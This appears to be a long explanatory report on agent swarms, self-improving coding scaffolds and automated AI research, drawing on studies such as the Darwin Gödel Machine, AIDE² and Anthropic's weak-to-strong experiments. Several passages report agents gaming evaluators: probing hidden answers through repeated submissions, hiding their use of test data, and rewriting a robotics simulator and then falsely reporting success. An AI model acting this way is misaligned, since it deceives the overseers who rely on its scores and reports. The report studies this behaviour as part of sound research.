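Here σ is the time workers lose because they share something, such as a file only one of them can change at a time, and κ is the time they spend keeping up with each other's changes. If κ is zero, the formula is the same as the one for effective team size, with σ in place of the correlation between agents, and the speed cannot exceed 1/σ.

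The κ term grows with the square of N, so a κ too small to matter in a small team eventually dominates as the team grows. With σ = 0.02 and κ = 0.0001, ten agents work 8.4 times as fast as one, and 100 agents work 25 times as fast. But 1,000 agents work only 8.3 times as fast, slightly slower than ten, and 10,000 agents are slower than one. These values of σ and κ are invented too, and nobody knows the real ones for a modern swarm.

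Messages between agents are one source of this quadratic growth. *s$^3$* (2026), a paper on training swarms, notes that if every agent broadcasts once, each of the N agents receives N − 1 messages. That makes 90 deliveries for ten agents, 9,900 for a hundred and about 100 million for 10,000. Each message also takes up space in the recipient's context window, leaving less for the recipient's own work.

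Large swarms also need more reliable messages. Suppose each agent holds one piece of information, one agent has to collect them all, and each transfer succeeds 99% of the time. With four agents, all three transfers succeed 97% of the time. With 100 agents, all 99 succeed only 37% of the time, and each transfer would have to be about 99.9% reliable for all of them to succeed 90% of the time. *s$^3$* contrasts such tasks with searches in which any agent could find the answer alone. In a search, a lost message may lead two agents to try the same thing, but it doesn't make the whole job fail.

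*Avalon-M1* (2026) trained agents to work in organisations and found that as the organisations grew, code output rose less than proportionally and public communication rose more than proportionally. It also cites Qian and colleagues, who connected more than a thousand agents in networks and found logistic growth, an S-shaped curve that levels off. Those agents weren't trained to work together, so a swarm of newer models might level off later.

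A swarm can avoid most of the messages if its agents don't all talk to each other. In a tree, where each agent reports only to the one above it, 10,000 agents have 9,999 connections. But two agents in different branches may duplicate each other's work without detecting it.

### Rebuilding SQLite with two swarms

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, ran into several of these problems in practice. In January 2026, it had thousands of agents build a web browser (Willison, 2026). Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, an account of Cursor's later work, describes the browser as a working proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software". The company then redesigned the swarm and compared the old and new versions on another large job, rebuilding the database program SQLite in the programming language Rust.

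The agents received SQLite's 835-page manual but not its source code, its tests or internet access. Planner agents split the job into parts, split those parts again and handed the smallest pieces to worker agents. Cursor graded the result on a public test suite with millions of database queries, without telling the agents that the suite existed. Both swarms had the same models and the same amount of time.

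After four hours, the new swarm's databases passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old swarm's passed between 11% and 77%. Every version of the new swarm later reached 100%. Both swarms used the same models, so the improvement came from the scaffold. But the models had very probably seen SQLite's source code in training, so the scores may be weaker evidence of how well the swarms can design a program from scratch.

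In the runs with Grok 4.5, a swarm's activity was a poor measure of its output. In about two hours, the old swarm saved 68,000 changes to the code, roughly 70 times as many as the new one made in the same time. It also produced more than 70,000 conflicts between changes, and Cursor had to stop it. The most contested file, which 1,173 different agents had edited, accounted for 7,771 of those conflicts. The new swarm had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours.

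In the old swarm, some planners built the same component without knowing about each other, and the code ended up with three separate packages for handling SQL. In the new swarm, planners have to make the design decisions themselves and must not leave the same question to two branches of the tree. They record their decisions in shared documents that the code references, so another agent can find contradictions by comparing them.

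Other changes dealt with crowding. When two workers changed the same file, each tended to overwrite the other's work or discard its own. A neutral third agent now merges their changes. When a file grows too large, the scaffold blocks further changes until an agent splits it. Cursor also replaced Git, the standard program for managing changes to code, because Git could not keep up with hundreds of agents working at once.

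In Gunther's terms, these changes lower σ and κ. But Cursor made them all at once and did not vary the number of agents, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each change contributed or what λ was before and after.

The final score can also hide a difference between the two swarms. With Anthropic's Fable 5 as planner and a cheaper model, Composer 2.5, as worker, both eventually passed every test, but the old swarm needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. Longer code is usually harder to change, so the gap would probably matter a good deal to anyone maintaining the program.

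It is less clear that the job needed a swarm. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 alone but graded those runs only informally, and Lin draws no conclusions about their quality, though he would expect both models to do well. He suspects the swarm's advantage comes less from working in parallel than from keeping irrelevant detail out of each agent's context. Planners never see the low-level code, and workers never have to remember the whole plan. If he is right, much of the benefit comes as soon as the work is divided at all, which would fit the large gain from 1 to 10 agents in Anthropic's tests.

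Dividing the work between two models also made it much cheaper. A run that used GPT-5.5 for everything cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. With Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker, the run cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. This 23-fold reduction in worker costs more than offsets the sixfold increase in agent-hours that 100 agents need at λ = 0.6. With Fable 5 as planner, planning cost slightly less than with Opus 4.8, but the workers used several times as many tokens and the whole run cost substantially more.

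### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The open problem was whether their solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth or can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to Naam, OpenAI's agents produced their solution to the problem in an 88-hour run.

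The institute can't approve OpenAI's proof yet, because its rules require publication, then at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. If the proof turns out to have a gap, the run will be much weaker evidence of what a swarm can do.

The swarm also had human help. *Avalon-M1*, which cites Brown's interview with Patel, describes what appears to be this run. OpenAI researchers chose which version of the problem each group of agents worked on, moved agents between problems and used Codex to carry insights from one group to another. The 10,000 agents were therefore split into several groups, and the group that found the decisive idea may have been much smaller. OpenAI never tried the problem with a single agent.

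According to Understanding AI, Brown gave most of the credit to the unreleased model that the agents ran on and said, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." He had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents and thought that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tested this because such runs are expensive.

A percentage of credit is hard to interpret when a result needs both a good model and enough work. Understanding AI suggests that Brown may mean that one copy of the model would have found the proof eventually. The run used 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours, about 100 years of work for one agent. If λ was 0.6, a lone agent would have needed only about 250 times as long as the swarm, or two and a half years. At 0.5 it would have needed one year, and at 0.7 more than six. A company might reasonably see that as only a difference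 in speed, but a lone agent would also have to keep making progress for years, which nobody has shown an agent can do.

The missing run with 1,000 agents would narrow this down. At λ = 0.6, a tenth of the agents would need about four times as long, or roughly 15 days, and would use only 40% of the agent-hours. If 1,000 agents finished in four or five days, that would mean returns had nearly levelled off and most of the 10,000 agents were unnecessary. If they were still stuck after several months, that would mean the larger swarm had contributed something beyond the speedup that λ predicts. One run of each size would not be conclusive, since a proof can depend on a lucky idea. OpenAI would also have to use a model that had not seen the solution.

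OpenAI's later results in mathematics give some support to Brown's view. In October 2026, the company released what thezvi's *AI #189* describes as solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, along with many others. Each problem took an average of three hours of computation at the level of OpenAI's Pro setting, a tiny fraction of what the Navier–Stokes run used. If the solutions hold up, a strong model can solve many open problems without anything like 10,000 agents. But these 90 are the problems that could be solved with little computation, so the other 410 would be a better test of whether a large swarm helps.

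## Systems that rewrite their own scaffolding

Cursor's engineers worked out what had gone wrong in one swarm and redesigned its scaffold by hand. A coding agent can attempt the same on its own scaffold. Since 2023, researchers have built systems that repeat this for dozens of rounds without human help, and some have more than doubled their starting scores. Whether such systems could speed up AI progress depends on whether each improved version is also better at making the next improvement.

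### How the loop works

A coding agent might have only one editing tool, which replaces a whole file at once, so the agent often damages long files. The agent, or another model, reads the records of the agent's failed tasks and proposes a fix, such as a tool that replaces a single passage. The agent writes the new tool into its own code, and the system runs the changed agent on a set of test tasks. If the changed agent does well, the system keeps it, and it makes the next change using the new tool.

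*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) writes the agent after t rounds as (θ, Σₜ), where θ is the model's fixed weights and Σₜ is the current scaffold. Developers usually also fix the evaluator (the test tasks and how they are scored) and the search procedure (the rules for choosing which version to edit and which to keep). An agent that could edit its own evaluator could get a perfect score without improving. *CARE* (2026), citing a recent taxonomy, calls improvement against fixed external criteria "bounded" and contrasts it with "open-ended" systems that can also change the mechanisms governing improvement.

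A program that tries a hundred settings and keeps the best one improves step by step, but its gains don't compound, because it is no better at searching at the end than at the start. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) therefore uses "recursive gain" as its criterion. A system achieves this if it helps build a successor that needs less work to find the next improvement of similar size, or that finds a bigger one on the same budget. On this definition, recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from one system to the next.

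Each time an agent improves its own scaffold, it may get better at finding improvements, but it also uses up some of the easy ones, so the number of attempts each improvement takes reflects both effects. Suppose an agent needs 10 attempts to find its first improvement, and the improved agent needs 20 to find another of the same size. If the original agent would have needed 40 to find the second improvement, the new agent is twice as good at improving scaffolds, but progress has still slowed. An experimenter can measure the change in skill by giving both agents the same scaffold to improve on the same budget. Progress accelerates only if the agent's skill grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. If each gain is instead half as large as the one before, a first gain of 10 points leads to a total of less than 20, however long the loop runs.

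### From proofs to tests

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real agent, so later systems run tests instead.

The Self-Taught Optimizer (2023) starts with an "improver", a program that uses a language model to raise another program's score, and then runs the improver on its own code. According to *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. The method therefore depends on starting with a good enough model.

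Automated Design of Agentic Systems (2024) describes a system in which a model designs agents, tests them and uses the results to design better ones. The system may find a very good agent, but its improvements can't compound, because the new agents never replace the designer and the designer does not get better at designing agents.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the agent that solves the test problems also edits its own code. The run begins with one simple agent that can use a command line and view or overwrite whole files. The system archives every agent that can still edit code, including those with low scores, because a poor version may lead to a good one later.

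Each round starts by choosing a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of an untried agent that solves only 20%. The formula favours good agents but keeps sending the search back to neglected ones.

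A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the record of one of the parent's failures and describes a single general improvement. The parent makes that change to its own code, creating a child. The child first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on SWE-bench the most promising children attempt another 140.

After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. On a sample of 50 tasks from Polyglot, a programming test in several languages, a run that used o3-mini for the test tasks rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The agents learned to view parts of a file, replace single passages, make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best attempt. The final agents were about as good as open-source scaffolds built by people, but on SWE-bench they trailed the best closed ones.

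Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit (no self-modification) | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept (no archive) | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without self-modification is the most informative test of whether improvements compound. It kept the archive, but the starting agent made every change, so improved agents never produced further improvements. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. The 11-point difference is the best estimate of what self-modification added. The improved agents also broke their own code less often. About 51% of the children in the full system could still edit code, compared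 with 32.5% when the starting agent made the edits.

This is some evidence of recursive gain, but the comparison wasn't at equal cost. The full system took about two weeks and $22,000 on SWE-bench, while the versions without self-modification or without an archive cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues reply that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stagnates, and they report that gains tapered off quickly without self-modification. They repeated only the full system's run, three times on Polyglot, and it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The versions with parts removed might vary more.

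Self-modification also needed the archive. When the system always edited its best agent, roughly as the Self-Improving Coding Agent (also from 2025) does, it performed about as well as the version with no self-modification.

None of these results show that improvement sped up. The system had no better way of choosing parents or diagnosing failures in round 80 than in round 1, and its score dipped twice on the way to the best agent. The starting agent was also deliberately basic, so much of the gain came from adding tools that human engineers already used. Better agents also usually cost more to run, so part of the gain may come from extra inference compute.

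The SWE-bench scaffold also worked with other models, raising the score on 200 tasks from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23.0% to 33.0% with o3-mini. But moving the Polyglot scaffold from o3-mini to the two Claude models added only 1.3 and 1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues count both cases as evidence of generality, but this is hard to accept for the second. A scaffold that compensates for one model's weaknesses may not help a model much if it doesn't have them.

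### Higher scores and better tests

Later systems changed how the search picks agents and edits. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the performance of all its descendants instead of by its own score. An agent that solves few tasks can rank highly if its descendants perform very well. The search thus selects for the ability to improve, but it must produce many descendants before it can estimate that ability.

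The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) has the highest score. In earlier systems, an agent usually planned a change from one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine compares attempts under controlled conditions to find which features of an agent help. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), it solved 78.3% of a 60-task sample of SWE-bench and 93.3% of Polyglot with the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The scaffold scored 96.9% on Polyglot when moved to DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

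The newer model could account for most of the gap between the Darwin Gödel Machine's 50.0% and this 78.3%. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu et al., 2026) found that a related model, Qwen3.6-27B, solves 62.6% of SWE-bench Verified in a standard, unevolved scaffold. The 78.3% also comes from only 60 tasks, of which 47 were solved, so its margin of error is about 10 points either way.

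Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made one of the fixed parts editable instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions for diagnosing failures never change, and the system relies on gains in coding ability to make it better at improving itself. This makes sense for coding tasks, but an agent that gets better at writing poetry does not get better at editing its own code. A hyperagent can therefore also edit the procedure it uses to change itself. Successive versions of the agent added a lasting memory and a record of how earlier changes had performed.

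The researchers developed hyperagents on two tasks, reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, then used them to produce agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The hyperagents were still effective at producing agents for the new task, and nearly all the benefit came from their improved procedure for making changes, not from the part that solves tasks. This is better evidence of recursive gain than a rising score because it tests the improver on a new task. However, *Hyperagents* does not claim that the improvement accelerates. In the main experiments, the model, the evaluator and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. On Polyglot, the gains were only comparable to the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

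### Seven improvements in eight days

The company Weco AI applied the loop to an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a model to a target score or improving another agent's prompts. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, AIDE², in which an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent. The inner agent then works on a set of tasks with a fixed dollar budget for tokens and experiments, so a rewritten agent can't score higher just by spending more. The inner agent sees one set of scores while it works, and the outer loop judges it on another set that the inner agent never sees.

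Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. Seven of them raised the best score, which rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside tests, including one on weather forecasting, a subject that had played no part in the selection.

The seven improvements came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The first took two proposals and the second took four. The other five each took more, 16 on average, and the last 14 proposals produced nothing. The number of improvements is weak evidence of a trend. If the 100 grades were random draws from one distribution, with no rewrite building on another, the best grade would still rise about four times on average (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2). Two other runs had two and four improvements. The outside tests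 are much better evidence that the final agent had improved.

The main run could not have compounded much anyway. Srikanth and colleagues call the loop recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits, but the human-built agent made every edit, using the more capable Claude Opus 4.7. The discovered agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash and never took over the editing. The run is therefore closer to the Darwin Gödel Machine without self-modification than to the full system.

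In a separate test, a discovered agent did become the outer agent and continued to find improvements. This is the right experiment for measuring compounding, but the results were too noisy, and further runs too expensive, to tell whether the discovered agent was better at finding improvements than the human-built one.

### Training on a team's transcripts

The systems described so far don't change the model's weights, so they can improve only as much as a better scaffold allows. Training can overcome this limit. For example, a team of agents may do better than a single agent because its scaffold tells it to divide the work and check each part. The developer can save transcripts of the team's successful work, remove the scaffold's instructions and train the model to produce the same behaviour without them. The weights then hold some of the gain that came from the scaffold, and a new scaffold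 can build on the improved model.

The idea goes back to iterated amplification, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano developed in the late 2010s. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives them to copies of an AI system and combines the answers. The developer then trains the system to give the combined answer directly, and the person repeats the process with copies of the trained system. Christiano wanted a safe way to train AI on questions too hard for people to judge. His scheme kept a person in charge of the copies, at least at the start.

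Lee and colleagues, from Sakana AI and UC Berkeley, used one model, Qwen3.6-27B, for all the jobs. For each of nine research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy, the model wrote a workflow, a set of instructions that defines subagents, their order of work and what each must report. Copies of the model carried out the task, compared the result with the best one so far and revised the workflow. The search found no helpful workflow for one task. For the other eight, the model ran the best workflow 18 times and ranked the results. The researchers then trained the model on 119 of the best transcripts, with the workflow removed from the lead agent's prompt, and repeated the whole cycle with the trained model.

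After two cycles, the model scored 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per output token on four tests of research and data analysis. The scores themselves are less impressive.

| Test | Original model | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench (tasks solved) | 28.8% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
| MLR-Bench (papers, scored out of 10) | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench (share of checklist met) | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
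| DSBench (1 = best human reference) | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks solved) | 37.5% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (tasks solved) | 62.6% | 61.8% | 61.1% |

On DSBench, the score rose by only 2%, so nearly all the gain per token came from using fewer tokens. On MLR-Bench, the model finished 50 of 60 papers after two cycles, up from 31 before training, but the average score of finished papers fell slightly, from 3.07 to 2.88. None of the MLR-Bench runs used a subagent, so the model may have learned to finish long jobs rather than to work with subagents. The two ordinary programming tests showed no gain.

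On three research tasks kept out of training, the second cycle helped more than the first. Outside models rated the once-trained model's results above the original's in 53.9% of judgments, and the twice-trained model's above the once-trained model's in 60.8%. Most of the other research scores also rose more in the second cycle. Compounding would produce this pattern, but two cycles are very few, and the evidence for a gain depends on the unit of comparison. The second-cycle rise on MLR-Bench looks significant across whole trials (p = 0.011) but not across the 12 tasks (p = 0.23).

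Lee and colleagues also had the original model carry out workflows from both generations. The outside judges preferred results from the trained model's workflows 64% of the time, so training made the system better at finding workflows. But this comparison included the tasks in the training data, and the trained model had also carried out and judged the trial runs during its own search.

Much of the training's benefit came from making the model do unprompted what a few lines of instructions could already make it do. Without instructions to form a team, the original model used a subagent successfully in 1 of 110 runs, and the twice-trained model did so in 87. But when the researchers gave the original model a general instruction to organise a team, it used subagents in all 110 runs. The once-trained model's win rate against the original was 62.4% when neither model received this instruction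 and 53.5% when both did.

Training also didn't capture all of the gain from the workflows. When the once-trained model worked without a workflow, judges preferred its output to the best work of teams using a workflow only 17.3% of the time. *Harness-S* (2026) tries a related method, in which other scaffolds solve tasks that the base system failed and the developer trains the successful behaviour into one model. In either method, the next cycle needs a scaffold that adds something the model hasn't learned. If teams help less as the model improves, each cycle will produce a smaller gain.

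### Good scores for the wrong reasons

A loop that keeps the best of many scores selects partly for luck. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on its 50-task sample but 30.7% on the full test, so the gain over the starting agent fell from 24 points to 16.5. Luck can also decide a single comparison. In one of Lee and colleagues' searches, two successive rounds used identical workflows. Judges unanimously preferred the first round's result to the original model's but unanimously rejected the second's, because the agent had got stuck repeating one command in the second round.

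Giving the original scaffold more attempts may work as well as evolving a new one. *Dalek* describes an experiment with matched feedback and inference budgets in which automatic scaffold evolution did not consistently beat simple ways of using more computation at run time. The evolved scaffolds also did not transfer well to new tasks. The outside tests of AIDE² are a counterexample, perhaps because its developers chose varied tasks and judged rewrites on hidden scores.

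Agents may also learn to exploit the evaluator, which is called reward hacking. During the AIDE² run, the rate of reward hacking on a separate set of kernel-writing tasks fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-built agent, even though AIDE² never selected against reward hacking directly. This goes against the worry that optimising for a score makes agents cheat more, but an agent with a rate of 32% still needs checking.

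The risk is greater when a model judges its own work. *CARE* warns that biases shared by the models that produce and evaluate an answer can reinforce errors. Agreement between Qwen3.6-27B's judgments and those of the stronger outside models rose from 73% to 93% over two cycles, but the outside models can be wrong too. In one robotics task, the trained model's agents failed to push objects and pull levers in a simulation. They rewrote the simulator so that objects moved straight to the goal, then reported success. The outside judges preferred this result to the original model's in five of six judgments.

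## Teams of agents doing AI research

A self-improving scaffold needs a score to separate good changes from bad ones, and some AI research has such a score. For instance, researchers can judge a new training method by whether it raises a model's accuracy on a test. On questions like this, teams of agents have beaten the human results that researchers compared them with. On open-ended questions, where somebody has to decide what would count as an answer, agents have run the experiments competently but written papers that experts rejected.

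### Nine agents and a weak teacher

People may one day have to train models that know more than they do. AI safety researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by letting a weak model teach a stronger one. They want to know how much of the stronger model's ability comes out despite the teacher's mistakes. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

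They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the one the student reaches when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible score is 80%, a student that learns from the teacher and scores 65% has a PGR of 0.25.

In the main test, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The nine agents recovered 97% in five days. They worked for a combined 800 hours, and the computation and model calls cost about $18,000.

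Each agent proposed its own ideas, trained models to test them, and shared findings and code with the others. One method, which the researchers singled out as alien, used the stronger model's internal representation of each training example. It rated a label as more reliable if similar examples had the same label, and it discarded the less reliable half of the data. This method recovered 75% of the gap.

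The experiment wasn't designed to isolate the effect of teamwork. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' 800, and Wen and colleagues don't report giving a single agent that much time. They did compare two teams of nine agents that differed by a line or so of instruction per agent. In the successful team, each agent began with a different and deliberately vague suggestion, such as changing the weight of some of the data. In the other team, the agents had no suggestions and soon settled on a few approaches. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that this second team recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the humans, so it must have recovered less than 70%.

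In informal development runs, agents did worse when Wen and colleagues gave them more detailed instructions that prescribed a sequence of steps from proposal to analysis. They rushed an untested idea into a full training run, whereas agents without a fixed workflow tried a small experiment first. Agents also did better with a copy of all the team's findings in their own workspace than with a database they had to search. With the copy, they could come across useful results they would not have known to look for.

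### Gaming the score, and leaving the test behind

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to pick it, ignoring the teacher. On a coding test, where the student had to judge whether programs were correct, an agent simply ran the programs. Agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so some took the five questions they were least sure about and found the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

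None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it found, but even without cheating, part of the 97% may be luck, because the agents had unlimited submissions and chose their methods with the help of the same test questions that produced the final score.

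Testing the methods on new tasks is a better check. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, where it did about twice as well as humans. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. It relied heavily on the stronger model's untrained guesses, which were poor for code.

Anthropic then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production infrastructure. The improvement was half a point, small enough to be noise. Anthropic's summary calls this idea the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap. The method prompts the stronger model to judge each example itself, then uses its answers to estimate which of the teacher's labels are wrong. On the production data, these judgments were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect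 that their prompting was too crude, and they tried only one idea. But they also conclude that their agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the particular models and data they are given, and a discovery that works only on a small model won't help a laboratory improve a frontier model.

The August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), made such overfitting harder. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of ten faults in small models, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Each agent had to write a program that trained the model in about half an hour on one chip. Its score was the geometric mean of its improvements on three to five tests. Closing 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another gives √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3, rather than the ordinary average of 0.5, and the score is zero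 if any one test shows no improvement. A separate model inspected each program before it ran, and an evaluator rejected trained models that had lost general ability.

For each fault, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a test the agents did not know about. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When agents worked towards a single test, their results did not generalise, which supports using several. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and some hid that they had used test data.

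For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. I find the costs more informative. At about $4 an hour per agent, running all five for 48 hours costs $960 in model calls, plus the cost of the chips. At the researchers' rate of $150 an hour, an idea that takes eight hours costs $1,200. Even if the average human idea is much better, a laboratory can afford to test far more of the agents' ideas, as long as it has a score to rank them by.

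Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents in both groups had read the same survey of earlier research, so this result doesn't show that agents can do without human knowledge.

In the test closest to a real product, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, the early version came close to the released model's scores on the ten faults. This result goes further than the attempt with Sonnet 4, but it doesn't cover behaviour outside those ten faults. The training also improved the model's behaviour rather than its research ability, so it doesn't complete a loop of self-improvement. But the same trial-and-error method can work on capability. Agents have already beaten human experts at improving the training efficiency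 of a model about as good as GPT-2, a 2019 system.

### Two questions without a score

An agent can't rely on a score to decide which hypotheses are worth testing or when to give up on an approach. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how well agents make these decisions, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Those researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

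One question was about the personas language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is working with data unlike its training data. Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the open-source scaffold OpenClaw and could start subagents. Each had $3,000 for model calls and a separate budget for chips. Kirgis and colleagues gave them five days, then extended the limit to six.

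The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 (reject), and the detector paper scored 1 (strong reject). The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, so the low scores were not due to poor engineering. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. Both graders also thought the agents' first hypotheses were similar to the graders' own early ideas.

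The agents went wrong after the first disappointing results. They tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data, and dropped ambitious ideas after tests too weak to show whether they would work. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. The paper's grader called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

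Criticism didn't help much. The agents repeatedly asked a subagent to review their drafts, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Neither started again, although each could have given the question to a new subagent that knew nothing of the failed work. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. They also lost track of their instructions, and both papers were over the page limit.

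After pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues had already tried to fix some of these problems by giving Claude Fable 5 the logs and asking it to improve the scaffold. A model can only repair its scaffold if it can recognise what went wrong, but Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single example and missed the underlying problems, much as the research agents did.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to see whether a better scaffold or a different model would do better. They used the Ultra setting, which lets the model start its own team. This system found a realistic dataset, which the first agent had used only for a few late checks, but otherwise made many of the same mistakes. Its experiments were again too small and contributed nothing new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, leaving only a few hundred dollars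 for writing the paper.

Two questions are a small sample. The graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are publicly sceptical that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure, which may have pushed them towards negative results. The study doesn't cover the strongest models, since Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research and GPT-6 Astra came out after the study.

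Even so, extra agents would not obviously fix these failures. A hundred copies might all abandon the best idea after a weak test. If a few persisted and succeeded, somebody would still have to find their papers among the rest. AI reviewers could do that if they can tell good research from bad, but the experiment can't show whether they can, because both of its papers were bad. Experts could at least see how these two papers failed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper, describes a worse possibility, in which research looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice.

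### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. Both large laboratories published such evidence in September 2026.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of model output a day at customer prices. Willison reads OpenAI's chart as showing that this daily figure was almost nothing in February and about $150 in June. For each day a person worked, agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days.

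Researchers still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Naam notes that coding benchmarks had suggested agents could work alone on much longer tasks. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and OpenAI says that people still set the priorities and judge the results.

Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, a rating that includes doing large pieces under close direction. It isn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one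 time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the ratings come from Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

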